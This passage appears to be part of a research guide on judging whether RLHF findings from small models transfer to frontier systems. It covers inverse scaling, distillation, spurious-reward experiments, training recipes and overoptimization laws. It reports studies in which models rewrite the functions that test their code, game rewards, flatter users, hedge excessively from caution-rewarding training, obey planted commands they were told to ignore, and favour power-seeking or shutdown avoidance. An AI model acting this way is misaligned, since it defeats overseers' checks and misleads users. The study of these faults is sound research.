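Later researchers have questioned both the threshold and the ability itself. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the threshold in its title. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) examined models' behaviour and internal states, and concluded that the models were not morally sensitive and could not use outside feedback effectively while correcting themselves. If that is right, the 2023 experiments may have measured how well a model follows an instruction about bias, which is a narrower skill than moral self-correction. Ganguli and colleagues had themselves thought the behaviour needed both instruction-following and a grasp of concepts such as discrimination.

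### Inverse scaling, and trends that turn back

In 2022 a group of researchers offered prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions and had 11 winners. The organisers checked the tasks on several families of models, including private ones that contestants could not have tuned their entries to.

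"Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better" proposes four reasons why larger models do worse on some tasks. First, larger models have stronger expectations about familiar text. Asked for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", they are more likely to write "fonder". Second, they imitate human mistakes more faithfully, such as common errors in logic. Third, they may be able to solve an easier task that resembles the real one, but not yet able to notice the difference. Fourth, they are quicker to pick up accidental patterns in the examples they are given.

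Most of the models had no RLHF, and in those that did, it didn't reliably help. One task was to repeat a sentence exactly, including its typing errors. Larger models corrected the errors more often, and this trend was stronger in Anthropic's RLHF series than in models without RLHF, which is odd for models trained to follow instructions. But the organisers did not put the prompts into the dialogue format these models were designed for, which may have affected the result.

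Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose again, and on one it improved throughout.

One of the six involves rounding. A typical question asks for 93786.33378597 to two significant digits and gives the options 94000 and 93786.33. Someone who confused significant digits with decimal places would choose the second.

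| PaLM model | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% |

The first three models alone look like a clear case of inverse scaling. A straight line through their scores, with size on a logarithmic scale, predicts about 21% at 540B, almost 40 points below the actual score. Part of the early decline may be due to training data rather than size, because the 1B model was trained on 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and the others on 780 billion. The forecast would still be wrong without the 1B model, because accuracy falls by 11 points from 8B to 62B and then more than doubles at 540B.

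Wei and colleagues suggest an explanation but did not test it. The smallest models can't do either kind of rounding, so they mostly guess. Middle-sized models can round to decimal places and do so consistently, even when the question asks for the other kind, so they do worse than guessing. The largest models can tell which kind the question asks for. If this is right, the decline reflected growing ability, and a researcher could have suspected a reversal by looking at which wrong answers the 62B model gave.

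The prompt mattered about as much as size. With one solved example in front of the question, the 540B model scored 72.8%. When the same example included its reasoning, the score dropped to 32.5%, although that version also required a different scoring method. Other model families did not show PaLM's pattern. DeepMind's Chinchilla stayed close to chance on the rounding task, and several families fell well below chance and did not recover.

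A problem can remain even when scores start to improve again with model size. On the task of repeating sentences exactly, PaLM's scores from the smallest model to the largest were 92.6%, 72.8%, 76.7% and 82.7%, so the largest model was still worse than the smallest. Sometimes the small model's good score is an accident. On a logic task, the 1B model scored 100% and the 8B model scored 0%. Every correct answer in that dataset is "Yes", so a model that always answers "Yes" scores 100% without doing any logic.

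Trends can also reverse for the worse. In another task, the prompt told the model to repeat or capitalise sentences and to ignore any commands inside them. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute, roughly the amount used to train the contest's half-billion-parameter models. Models trained with more compute began to obey the planted commands. The models with the worst results at large scale included the RLHF series, probably because they had become better at following instructions, including those they had been told to ignore. This reversal is the more worrying one for safety, because a researcher who saw the problem shrink across several small models would have had no reason to keep checking for it.

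More recent work suggests that inverse scaling still occurs in current model families but affects a minority of questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) covered Llama models from 1B to 405B, along with smaller ranges of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Larger models did worse on 3.9% to 11.3% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, or 115 questions in total. The average gap on those questions was very large, partly because they were selected for larger models doing worse. According to the paper's title, limiting answer length reverses the ranking. That would mean much of the gap comes from how large models present their answers, which a developer can change without changing the model's size.

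### What else changes along with size

Released models that differ in size usually differ in other ways too, even in the older research families. In Wei and colleagues' table of training compute, the 70B Chinchilla model has ten times the parameters of the 7B one but used about 67 times the compute, because it was also trained on far more text. Developers of commercial families may also change the data, filtering and post-training, and they seldom document all of it.

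Deniz and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing models within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, whose members they describe as sharing an architecture and post-training. A combined score for safety, security and privacy rose quickly up to about 4B and slowly after that. For Qwen3.5, it rose from 59.0 at 0.8B to 73.4 at 4B, then only to 76.3 at 27B. They concluded that beyond 4B the alignment method matters more than size. If the post-training really was the same at every size, that is good news for anyone who works with small models. But some opposite changes cancel out in the combined score. Between the 9B and 27B models, fairness rose from 63.8 to 71.2 while privacy fell from 52.7 to 48.4.

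Distillation is a bigger threat to these comparisons. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one's outputs because this is cheaper than training it separately to the same standard. The small model may then show the large model's habits without having gone through the training that produced them. If both models flatter users equally, size may make no difference to flattery, or the small model may have copied the large one.

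How a developer distils a model can greatly affect how well it handles misleading wording. Deniz and colleagues compared two distilled versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, one trained on text from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and the other made with a method called IDA. They tested how well each model coped with small, misleading changes to the wording of simple language tasks. Distillation from R1 cut one base model's score from 56.9 to 2.6, whereas IDA lowered the score moderately on Llama and raised it on Qwen. The researchers attribute the R1 result to the models learning only from their teacher's text and never getting corrections on text they wrote themselves. In support, they show that the R1 versions' internal states had almost nothing in common with the base models' on the same prompts.

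The collapse is hard to dispute, but the explanation is less certain. The tasks each have only a few possible answers, so guessing would score far above 2.6. That suggests the distilled model often failed to give a usable answer, which is a different fault from being easily misled. Either way, a comparison across sizes that used this 8B model as its smallest would show a huge improvement that size didn't cause.

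One remedy is for researchers to train every size themselves with the same recipe, but "the same" could mean equal rounds of training or equal compute. Canale reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had trained eight sizes of text classifier to resist attacks. To spend similar amounts of compute on each, they had given the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest 5. Across all eight sizes, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of robustness grew as size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. Among the four smallest sizes, which had the same number of rounds, the estimated exponent was 0.25, with an uncertainty range from −0.37 to 0.87. This comparison was cleaner, but it included too few models to settle how the compute needed changes with size.

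Canale then preregistered and ran a new experiment on Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5B to 72B. He used the same light fine-tuning method on every model and measured how much compute it took to correct a particular fault. Correcting false answers took about the same compute at every size. For answers that favoured things like seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the compute needed grew as model size to the power 0.48, so the 72B model needed about 11 times as much as the 0.5B one. The larger models were therefore easier to correct relative to their size, though this advantage shrank towards the top of the range. This is one of the better-controlled recent size series, but the models still differed in architecture and pretraining, and the trainable add-on made up nearly 2% of the smallest model and 0.3% of the largest. The corrections also used simple fine-tuning on two-choice questions, so they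 are only indirect evidence about RLHF.

Frontier systems are also harder to check because their developers often keep parameter counts secret. McKenzie and colleagues received some results for GPT-4 but no figure for its compute, so they put its scores at the right-hand edge of their graphs, off the compute scale. They also weren't sure whether GPT-4 belonged to the same series as GPT-3.

The same uncertainty affects a recent report of inverse scaling in safety-tuned models. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, gave models claims about what would have happened if events had gone differently. GPT-4 Turbo correctly rejected 75% of the invalid claims, while the newer GPT-5.2 rejected only 20%. GPT-5.2 mostly hedged, answering "conditional" 92% of the time. Chang calls this a "Scaling Paradox", but it compares two product generations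 whose sizes OpenAI has not published and whose training surely differed in many other ways. The result shows that a newer system can do worse, but not that size was the reason. Chang also found that GPT-5.2 hedged less, without retraining, when a second program checked whether its answer followed from its own reasoning. The model was apparently better able to judge the claims than its first answers showed, which suggests that the hedging came from training that rewards caution.

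### Capability instead of parameters

Parameter count is a poor measure of scale even when it is public. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla has 70 billion, yet they used almost the same training compute. McKenzie and colleagues plotted their results against compute because it predicts performance better. They warned that compute can still mislead in comparisons between model families that balance size and data differently. Compute also doesn't account for improvements in data and training methods, so a small model from 2026 may match a large one from 2022. On Deniz and colleagues' combined score, which measures trustworthiness rather than capability, the 9B Qwen3.5 scores slightly higher than the 70B Llama 3.3.

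It is often more useful to compare models by the ability a behaviour depends on than by size. Moral self-correction, for example, may depend mainly on following instructions. If so, it should emerge at a certain score on an instruction-following test, and 22B was just the size at which Anthropic's models of the time reached that score. A 4B model from 2026 that reaches the score should then correct itself when asked, and a 30B model that falls short should not. This would also explain how the 2023 finding and the later claim for smaller models could both be true. Researchers can run the test on a frontier system through its public interface, without knowing the system's size.

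Canale cites research finding that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a graph of one against the other may partly plot capability against itself. RLHF can change capability scores too, as Bai and colleagues found, and outsiders can usually measure a frontier system only after that training. A model's capability can also vary with how long it reasons. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents specially constructed tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. If a comparison doesn't fix the reasoning time, a difference in settings could look like a difference between models.

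Models matched on capability can still differ in how they were trained. An 8B model trained to imitate a much larger one may score the same in mathematics as a 70B model trained with reinforcement learning, but only the 70B model could have learned to exploit flaws in the reward.

When small models are weaker than frontier models at the relevant skill, large open-weight models can provide some of the missing evidence. A university group that can't retrain a 405B model can still rent the hardware to run one. If the developer has released both the base and post-trained versions, the group can run the same test on each to measure the overall effect of post-training at that size. This comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the other stages, but it extends the trend to a model far larger than any the group could train.

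## Comparing an academic training recipe with a laboratory's

Two models of the same size and ability can respond differently to RLHF if their developers trained them differently. Before applying a result from a small model to a company's system, a reader should therefore compare each part of the two recipes: the starting checkpoint, the preference data, the source of the reward, the algorithm, the order of the stages, the amount of reinforcement learning and the safety training.

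*Tulu 3* (2024) notes that most successful post-trained models come with limited information about their data, code or recipes. OpenAI and Anthropic described their RLHF in detail in 2022, but the technical reports and system cards that companies now publish with new models usually name the kinds of training used without giving the amounts.

### Two open recipes

Tülu 3 is a post-training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024 with its data and code. It starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The recipe applies instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning), then DPO, then RLVR with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm OpenAI had used for InstructGPT.

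Meta did not release Llama's pretraining data, so nobody outside the company can trace a Tülu 3 behaviour all the way back to its origin. The institute solved this problem by training its own base model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering text. They then post-trained the base model in several ways. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives the details for the 7B size:

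| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples with written-out reasoning | Starts from the fine-tuned Think model and adds about 2.2 million examples without the reasoning | None |
| DPO | About 200,000 pairs | About 260,000 pairs, some of them judged by a GPT model | None |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | The same stage as for Think | Applied directly to the base model, with separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction-following and general use |

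Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both apply DPO to preference comparisons and then rely mostly on RLVR, so neither uses RLHF in the classic sense. DPO trains no separate reward model, so there is none to exploit at that stage. A university experiment that trains a reward model on human comparisons and runs PPO against it is closer to InstructGPT than to Tülu 3 or Olmo 3.

### Random rewards that improved Qwen

The starting checkpoint is the ingredient with the best evidence behind it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran RLVR on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba that had become the usual choice for such research. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.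 The team trained it separately with each of five rewards, for 300 steps each time, and kept everything else the same.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

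Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the flawed rewards. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute's previous generation of models, improved substantially only when correct answers were rewarded. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved substantially only with rewards that carried real information about the answer. Spurious rewards mostly left the Llama and OLMo models unchanged or made them worse. The team also tested two published methods for training with very little supervision, one of which needs only a single example. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed to improve models from other families.

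Part of the cause was that Qwen2.5-Math already wrote a Python program in 65% of its answers and predicted the output without being able to run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, against 28.0% of the rest. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. To test whether writing code helped, the researchers made models open every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose 15 points without any training, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of its answers with code were right, against 40% of those without. Amplifying this habit would therefore improve one model's accuracy but reduce another's.

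Code can't fully explain the gain. When the team rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the score on MATH-500 still rose by as much as before. The untrained model was also sensitive to its prompt. A block of Latin placeholder text raised its score from 49.4% to 68.8%, about as much as training with random rewards did. Some of the reported gain may therefore have been recovery from a poor prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly objected that several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported starting scores that did not match official or standardised ones.

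### Competing explanations for the gains

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about which answers are right. GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's average, so random rewards should make any given answer less likely as often as they make it more likely. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With the limit at 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Over many updates, this favours what the model already does often. When the team switched clipping off, the average gain disappeared, though some runs still improved a lot.

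Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They repeated the training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times larger than clipping's contribution. That calculation doesn't rule out a meaningful effect from clipping, because the larger signal is random and tends to cancel out over many steps, while a small push in a constant direction adds up.

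Their own explanation is that strong models have less to lose from random rewards. If a model writes $G$ answers to a problem and $n_c$ of them are correct, random rewards deprive the correct answers of an expected

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

units of credit. With 16 answers the loss is 4 if half are correct, and 1.75 if 14 are. As evidence, Chen and colleagues show that a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 improved with random rewards, from 65.6% to 76.6% in one unclipped run before training became unstable, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way. But the expected loss in the formula equals all the credit that correct rewards would have given. The formula can explain why training damages a strong model less, but not where the improvement comes from.

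Another possible explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites an experiment in which models received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues had found something similar on the 2025 AIME, a competition with only 30 questions, held after all the models in their study had been released. The flawed rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. If the model had memorised the answers, its low initial score needs explaining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training switches the model from reasoning about a problem to retrieving a stored answer. Chen and colleagues' evidence is also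 weaker because, as they acknowledge, the distilled Llama's base model and teacher both show signs of contamination.

The newest experiments find gains that memorised answers can't explain. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from just before midtraining and one from 5 billion tokens into it. They had each checkpoint write a set of answers, assigned random rewards to the answers, and then trained both checkpoints on both sets, with 16 runs for each combination.

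| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical answers and identical rewards, although it had seen only about 0.1% more text. The single run behind the 80% accounts for nearly all of the average gain in its row. The last row is better evidence because no single run could produce so large an average. Mao and colleagues also found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic but reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs when rewarded for correct answers. Models with the same current ability may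 therefore respond differently to further training.

The cause is still disputed, but a result from Qwen2.5-Math alone can't be generalized to all language models. The finding about OLMo 2 also needs qualifying. Shao and colleagues saw no benefit from random rewards in that family, but Mao and colleagues, using different checkpoints, problems and training methods, sometimes saw a large one.

All of this concerns accuracy in mathematics, but the same mistake could occur in a study of sycophancy. In the invented experiment in which RLHF raised the caving rate from 18% to 31%, the base model might already have tended to cave. If training with random rewards raised the rate to 28%, the preference data would explain little of the increase. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as a control, along with tests on several model families. Model family also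 matters for reward hacking. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, whereas Qwen models of similar size did not.

### Starting from a model that has already had reinforcement learning

Since DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, developers of major open model families have routinely included reinforcement learning in post-training, which makes its side effects harder to study. If a researcher trains such a model on coding tasks and it starts to rewrite the tests, it may have learned to do so in the experiment or in the developer's earlier training. The earlier training could also have taught the model to avoid obvious cheating, which would suppress an effect the experiment would otherwise have produced.

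Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, chose older models for their main experiments so that any hacking would start in their own experiment. They gave models access to the function that tests their code and watched whether the models rewrote that function during reinforcement learning. The two models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, date from late 2024 and belong to the last generation before RLVR became standard. Both had already been through instruction tuning, so the choice doesn't remove every earlier influence.

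Shao and colleagues show that a model's earlier training can make RLVR results misleading. They tested two Qwen Instruct models that had already had reinforcement learning, and neither improved much with any reward, even for correct answers. They think the models had already gained what they could from that training. Someone who saw only those two models might conclude that RLVR doesn't work. But Tülu 3 8B, which had also had RLVR, still improved somewhat on MATH-500 with correct rewards and behaved much like the Llama model it came from. Earlier reinforcement learning is therefore a reason to doubt a model's results, but its effect varies between models.

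An older starting model makes it easier to identify the cause, but it is less like a frontier system, which has had a great deal of reinforcement learning. Wu and Tang partly addressed this by adding a check on Qwen3, a newer family. Alibaba used reinforcement learning on the flagship Qwen3 models and trained the smaller ones to imitate larger models, so the versions in this check got its effects only indirectly. After Wu and Tang's training, the 4B and 8B versions hacked the tests in 79.0% and 75.2% of cases, compared with 99.9% for Phi and 78.9% for Llama. Wu and Tang's remedy worked on all four models. For Qwen3, though, they report only the final rates, not how the hacking developed during training, so their account of its stages is still based on the two older models.

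A "base" model may already have been trained on data meant to prepare it for later stages of training. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, included instruction data and examples of written-out reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining for this purpose. Most developers of leading open-weight models don't disclose their midtraining data, and some models, such as Qwen3 32B, have no public base version.

### Preference data and the source of the reward

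The choice of preference data mainly affects sycophancy, because a model learns to flatter if the comparisons favour flattery. OpenAI and Anthropic relied on human annotators for their 2022 systems, while Olmo 3 relies much more on other models. Many of its comparisons pair a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and a GPT model judged some of the others. Companies can now draw on paid annotators, AI judges and user ratings (OpenAI partly blamed user ratings for GPT-4o's flattery), but outsiders seldom know the proportions or the instructions to annotators. Public datasets differ in how strongly they favour agreement, so the choice of dataset probably affects how sycophantic a trained model becomes. To demonstrate this effect, researchers would have to change the comparisons and keep the rest of the recipe fixed.

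A model can also learn flattery before it trains on preference comparisons. The fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3 Instruct include text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so the model may have copied some of its manners from OpenAI's systems. Testing the checkpoint from just after fine-tuning would show how much sycophancy was already there. Ettinger and colleagues also adjusted answer lengths in the DPO data to encourage concise replies, so a study that starts from Olmo 3 Instruct may find less padding, a common sign of overoptimization, than one that starts from another model.

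The source of the reward determines which errors a model can exploit. A learned reward model may favour confident or agreeable answers. A program that runs tests isn't affected by tone, but the model being trained may be able to edit the tests or write code that handles only the tested cases. Developers can also have an AI judge score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, but the model can then neglect whatever the rubric omits. Companies rarely publish their rubrics, so an outsider usually can't check whether a weakness found in an academic reward also exists in a company's.

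Shao and colleagues compared reward sources by changing only the reward between runs. The quality of the reward determined whether OLMo2-7B improved, but it made surprisingly little difference for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A team that tested a new reward model only on Qwen could therefore conclude that errors in the reward do little harm, and be wrong about other model families.

### Algorithm, order of stages and amount of training

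DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while online reinforcement learning scores answers that the model has just written. If the model produces an answer that earns a high reward it doesn't deserve, online training makes such answers more common, so the next batch contains more of them to reward. DPO has no such loop, so a model that rarely games its reward after DPO is weak evidence about reward hacking or overoptimization in a company's long online runs. Many academic groups, including Mao and colleagues, also save memory by training a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to a frozen model. An adapter restricts how the model can change, and whether that makes a hack easier or harder to learn needs to be tested.

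Seemingly minor technical settings can also matter. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, so a finding that a stronger penalty limits overoptimization can't explain that model's behaviour. Wu and Tang used a coefficient of 0.001, and companies seldom disclose theirs. Copying another recipe's settings doesn't guarantee equal training either. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than the Llama 3.1 models in Tülu 3, so two base models trained for the same number of steps at the same learning rate may end up at very different distances from where they started. OLMo 2's developers also used PPO for the smaller models and GRPO for the 32B one, so comparing those sizes also compares algorithms.

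The order of the stages affects the model that reinforcement learning starts from. Olmo 3 Think goes through fine-tuning and DPO before reinforcement learning, while RL-Zero skips both. DeepSeek trained R1 by alternating two rounds of supervised fine-tuning with two of reinforcement learning, and other companies may alternate more often. The best controlled evidence that earlier stages matter is Mao and colleagues' comparison of checkpoints, but it measured arithmetic. Researchers could use Olmo 3's public checkpoints to run the same kind of comparison for sycophancy or reward hacking. Outsiders can also retrain single stages. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, did this at the 7B size with one pass of DPO on eight GPUs and 450 steps of GRPO.

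The amount of reinforcement learning varies more than one would expect from the labels "open" and "proprietary". Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, including about 9 days of post-training. According to its announcement of Olmo 3.1, the Allen Institute for AI then resumed the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek's total for R1 is comparable at 147,000 GPU-hours, but it also covers an earlier model, R1-Zero, and the creation of fine-tuning data, and the GPUs may not have been equally fast. Current frontier companies may use far more.

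Most safety experiments are much smaller. Wu and Tang trained for 200 steps with 256 answers per step, or about 51,000 answers. Even in a run that short, the result depended on when training stopped. Their models first tried to rewrite the tests but did it badly, and by about step 10 they had largely gone back to solving the problems. Successful hacking became the main behavior only after about step 25. A team that stopped at step 20 would have reported that the models had given up cheating. Similarly, a company could train long enough for its model to find a hack that no academic run reaches.

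### Safety training

Companies usually include safety training in post-training, but academic experiments often leave it out. Golechha and colleagues, for example, omitted the training that gives an assistant its character. Safety training could change all three failures. Examples of polite disagreement might reduce flattery, and a penalty for tampering with tests might reduce reward hacking. Rewards for caution could also give the model a new target to overoptimize, making it hedge or refuse when it should answer.

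Most controlled experiments on safety training measure outcomes other than sycophancy or test tampering. Anthropic's 2022 experiment varied the weight on harmlessness data and measured the accuracy of reward models. *Safety Tax* measured the loss of reasoning ability when safety training came last. If a model trained with an academic recipe without safety training misbehaves more than a company's model, the missing safety training is one possible reason, but so are size and the other differences between the models.

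### A checklist for the methods section

1. **Which checkpoint did the researchers start from?** Look for the exact name. "Olmo-3-7B-Think" has already had reinforcement learning, whereas "Olmo-3-1025-7B" is the base model.
2. **Did they test more than one model family?** If they used only Qwen, treat the finding as one about Qwen until someone repeats it elsewhere.
3. **Did they include a run with random rewards?** Without one, the training may simply have amplified an old habit.
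4. **Could the model have seen the test questions?** Check whether the test is newer than the model.
5. **Who or what judged the comparisons?** Look for the instructions to annotators, and for text copied from another company's model.
6. **What gave the reward?** Ask whether a company's reward is likely to have the same weakness.
7. **How did they train?** Note whether the model learned from fixed pairs or from its own new answers, whether they trained all the weights, and how large the KL penalty was.
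8. **How long did they train, and how many times?** Prefer averages over several seeds to the best run, and check whether the behaviour was still changing when they stopped.
9. **What did they leave out?** Safety and character training are the most common omissions.

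## Judging overoptimization results

Researchers have measured overoptimization more precisely than sycophancy or reward hacking, and have fitted equations that give the gold reward after any amount of optimization. The original equations come from GPT-3 models with at most 6 billion parameters, so they may not predict when a company's model will start to get worse. Anyone applying them to a frontier system has to check separately whether the curve keeps its shape, whether its coefficients stay the same, and whether the remedies that flatten it still work.

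### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Measuring overoptimization with people is expensive. The changes in quality are small, so researchers need a great many human judgements at each of many points to see where quality peaks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost at OpenAI by using a large reward model in place of people. Their method has four steps:

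1. Choose a large reward model and treat its scores as the truth. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project.
2. Have the model that will be optimized, called the policy, write pairs of answers, and mark whichever answer the gold model scores higher as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and held back a tenth for testing.
3. Train smaller proxy reward models on the comparisons. Theirs ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
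4. Optimize the policy against one of the proxies and record both scores along the way.

The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments and 6 billion in a few. The gold model can score thousands of answers with little compute, so the researchers got a complete curve for every proxy.

An example from Gao and colleagues shows the main weakness of their method. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", they used a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model to pick the best of n answers from the policy. With 10 samples, the proxy picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, and with 30,000, a definition of a pothole. The gold model scored the pothole at 0.55 and the sponge at 0.48, although most people would prefer the sponge. The method therefore measures how far a small reward model departs from a larger one, which may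 differ from how far it departs from human judgement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results could fail to transfer to real training if reward models share errors. Their setup also leaves out cases where annotators choose an answer that only looks good.

### The two curves and where they peak

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. They set the starting policy's average score to 0 and measured gold scores in standard deviations. Two formulas fitted the results:

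$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In both formulas $\alpha$ drives the early improvement and $\beta$ the later decline. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which has the same symbol.)

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, and for reinforcement learning it is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$. Setting each to zero and squaring $d$ gives the KL at the peak:

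$$\mathrm{KL}^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\,2\alpha/\beta - 2}$$

The peak gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$ for best-of-n and $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. (The best-of-n peak occurs at distance $d = \alpha/2\beta$, which one caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the maximum score.) The table shows invented cases, all with $\alpha = 1$.

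| Method | β | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak | KL at which the gold score is back to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.2 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Best-of-n | 0.1 | 25 | 2.50 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |

For best-of-n, halving $\beta$ always quadruples the KL at the peak. The KL of best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so a peak at 6.25 nats corresponds to about 1,400 samples per question and a peak at 25 nats to about 200 billion. A team using the proxy with the smaller $\beta$ could sample 10,000 answers per question, see only improvement, and wrongly conclude that the proxy can't be overoptimized.

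The peak is even more sensitive to $\beta$ in reinforcement learning, because $\beta$ is inside an exponent. Reducing $\beta$ by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4, nearly triples the KL at the peak. If a team estimates $\beta$ at 0.4 but could be wrong by 10% either way, the peak could be anywhere from about 13 to 35 nats. Any change of model or dataset could cause an error that small, and it would make the predicted stopping point almost useless.

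The gold score is less sensitive to error in a coefficient, because the curve is fairly flat near its peak. A team that stops at 7.4 nats when the true peak is at 20 still gets 91% of the possible gain, while one that continues to 20 when the true peak is at 7.4 keeps 82%. When a coefficient is uncertain, stopping too early therefore loses less of the gain than stopping too late.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats of KL, then tested it with up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The gold scores followed the curve. This is good evidence that the formula extends to further optimization of the same models, but it isn't evidence about other models. The formula for reinforcement learning also extrapolated well from low KL to high KL, but the researchers had seen more of the data when they chose it. That formula can't hold near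 the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links the two coefficients to different errors in the proxy. A proxy's score is partly true quality and partly noise, so choosing answers with high scores also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. In the simplest case, if the noise has a quarter of the variance of true quality, only 80% of any gain in the proxy score reflects a gain in true quality. This error slows the rise of the gold score but can't make it fall. The paper attributes the fall to answers unlike those the proxy learned from, such as much longer ones.

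### Reward-model size and policy size

The size of the proxy reward model made a large difference. With the policy and the number of comparisons fixed, the coefficients changed smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could keep $\alpha$ the same for every proxy, as in the table above, and let only $\beta$ fall. With larger proxies, the peak therefore came later and was higher, which suggests that experiments with small reward models exaggerate how soon the decline begins.

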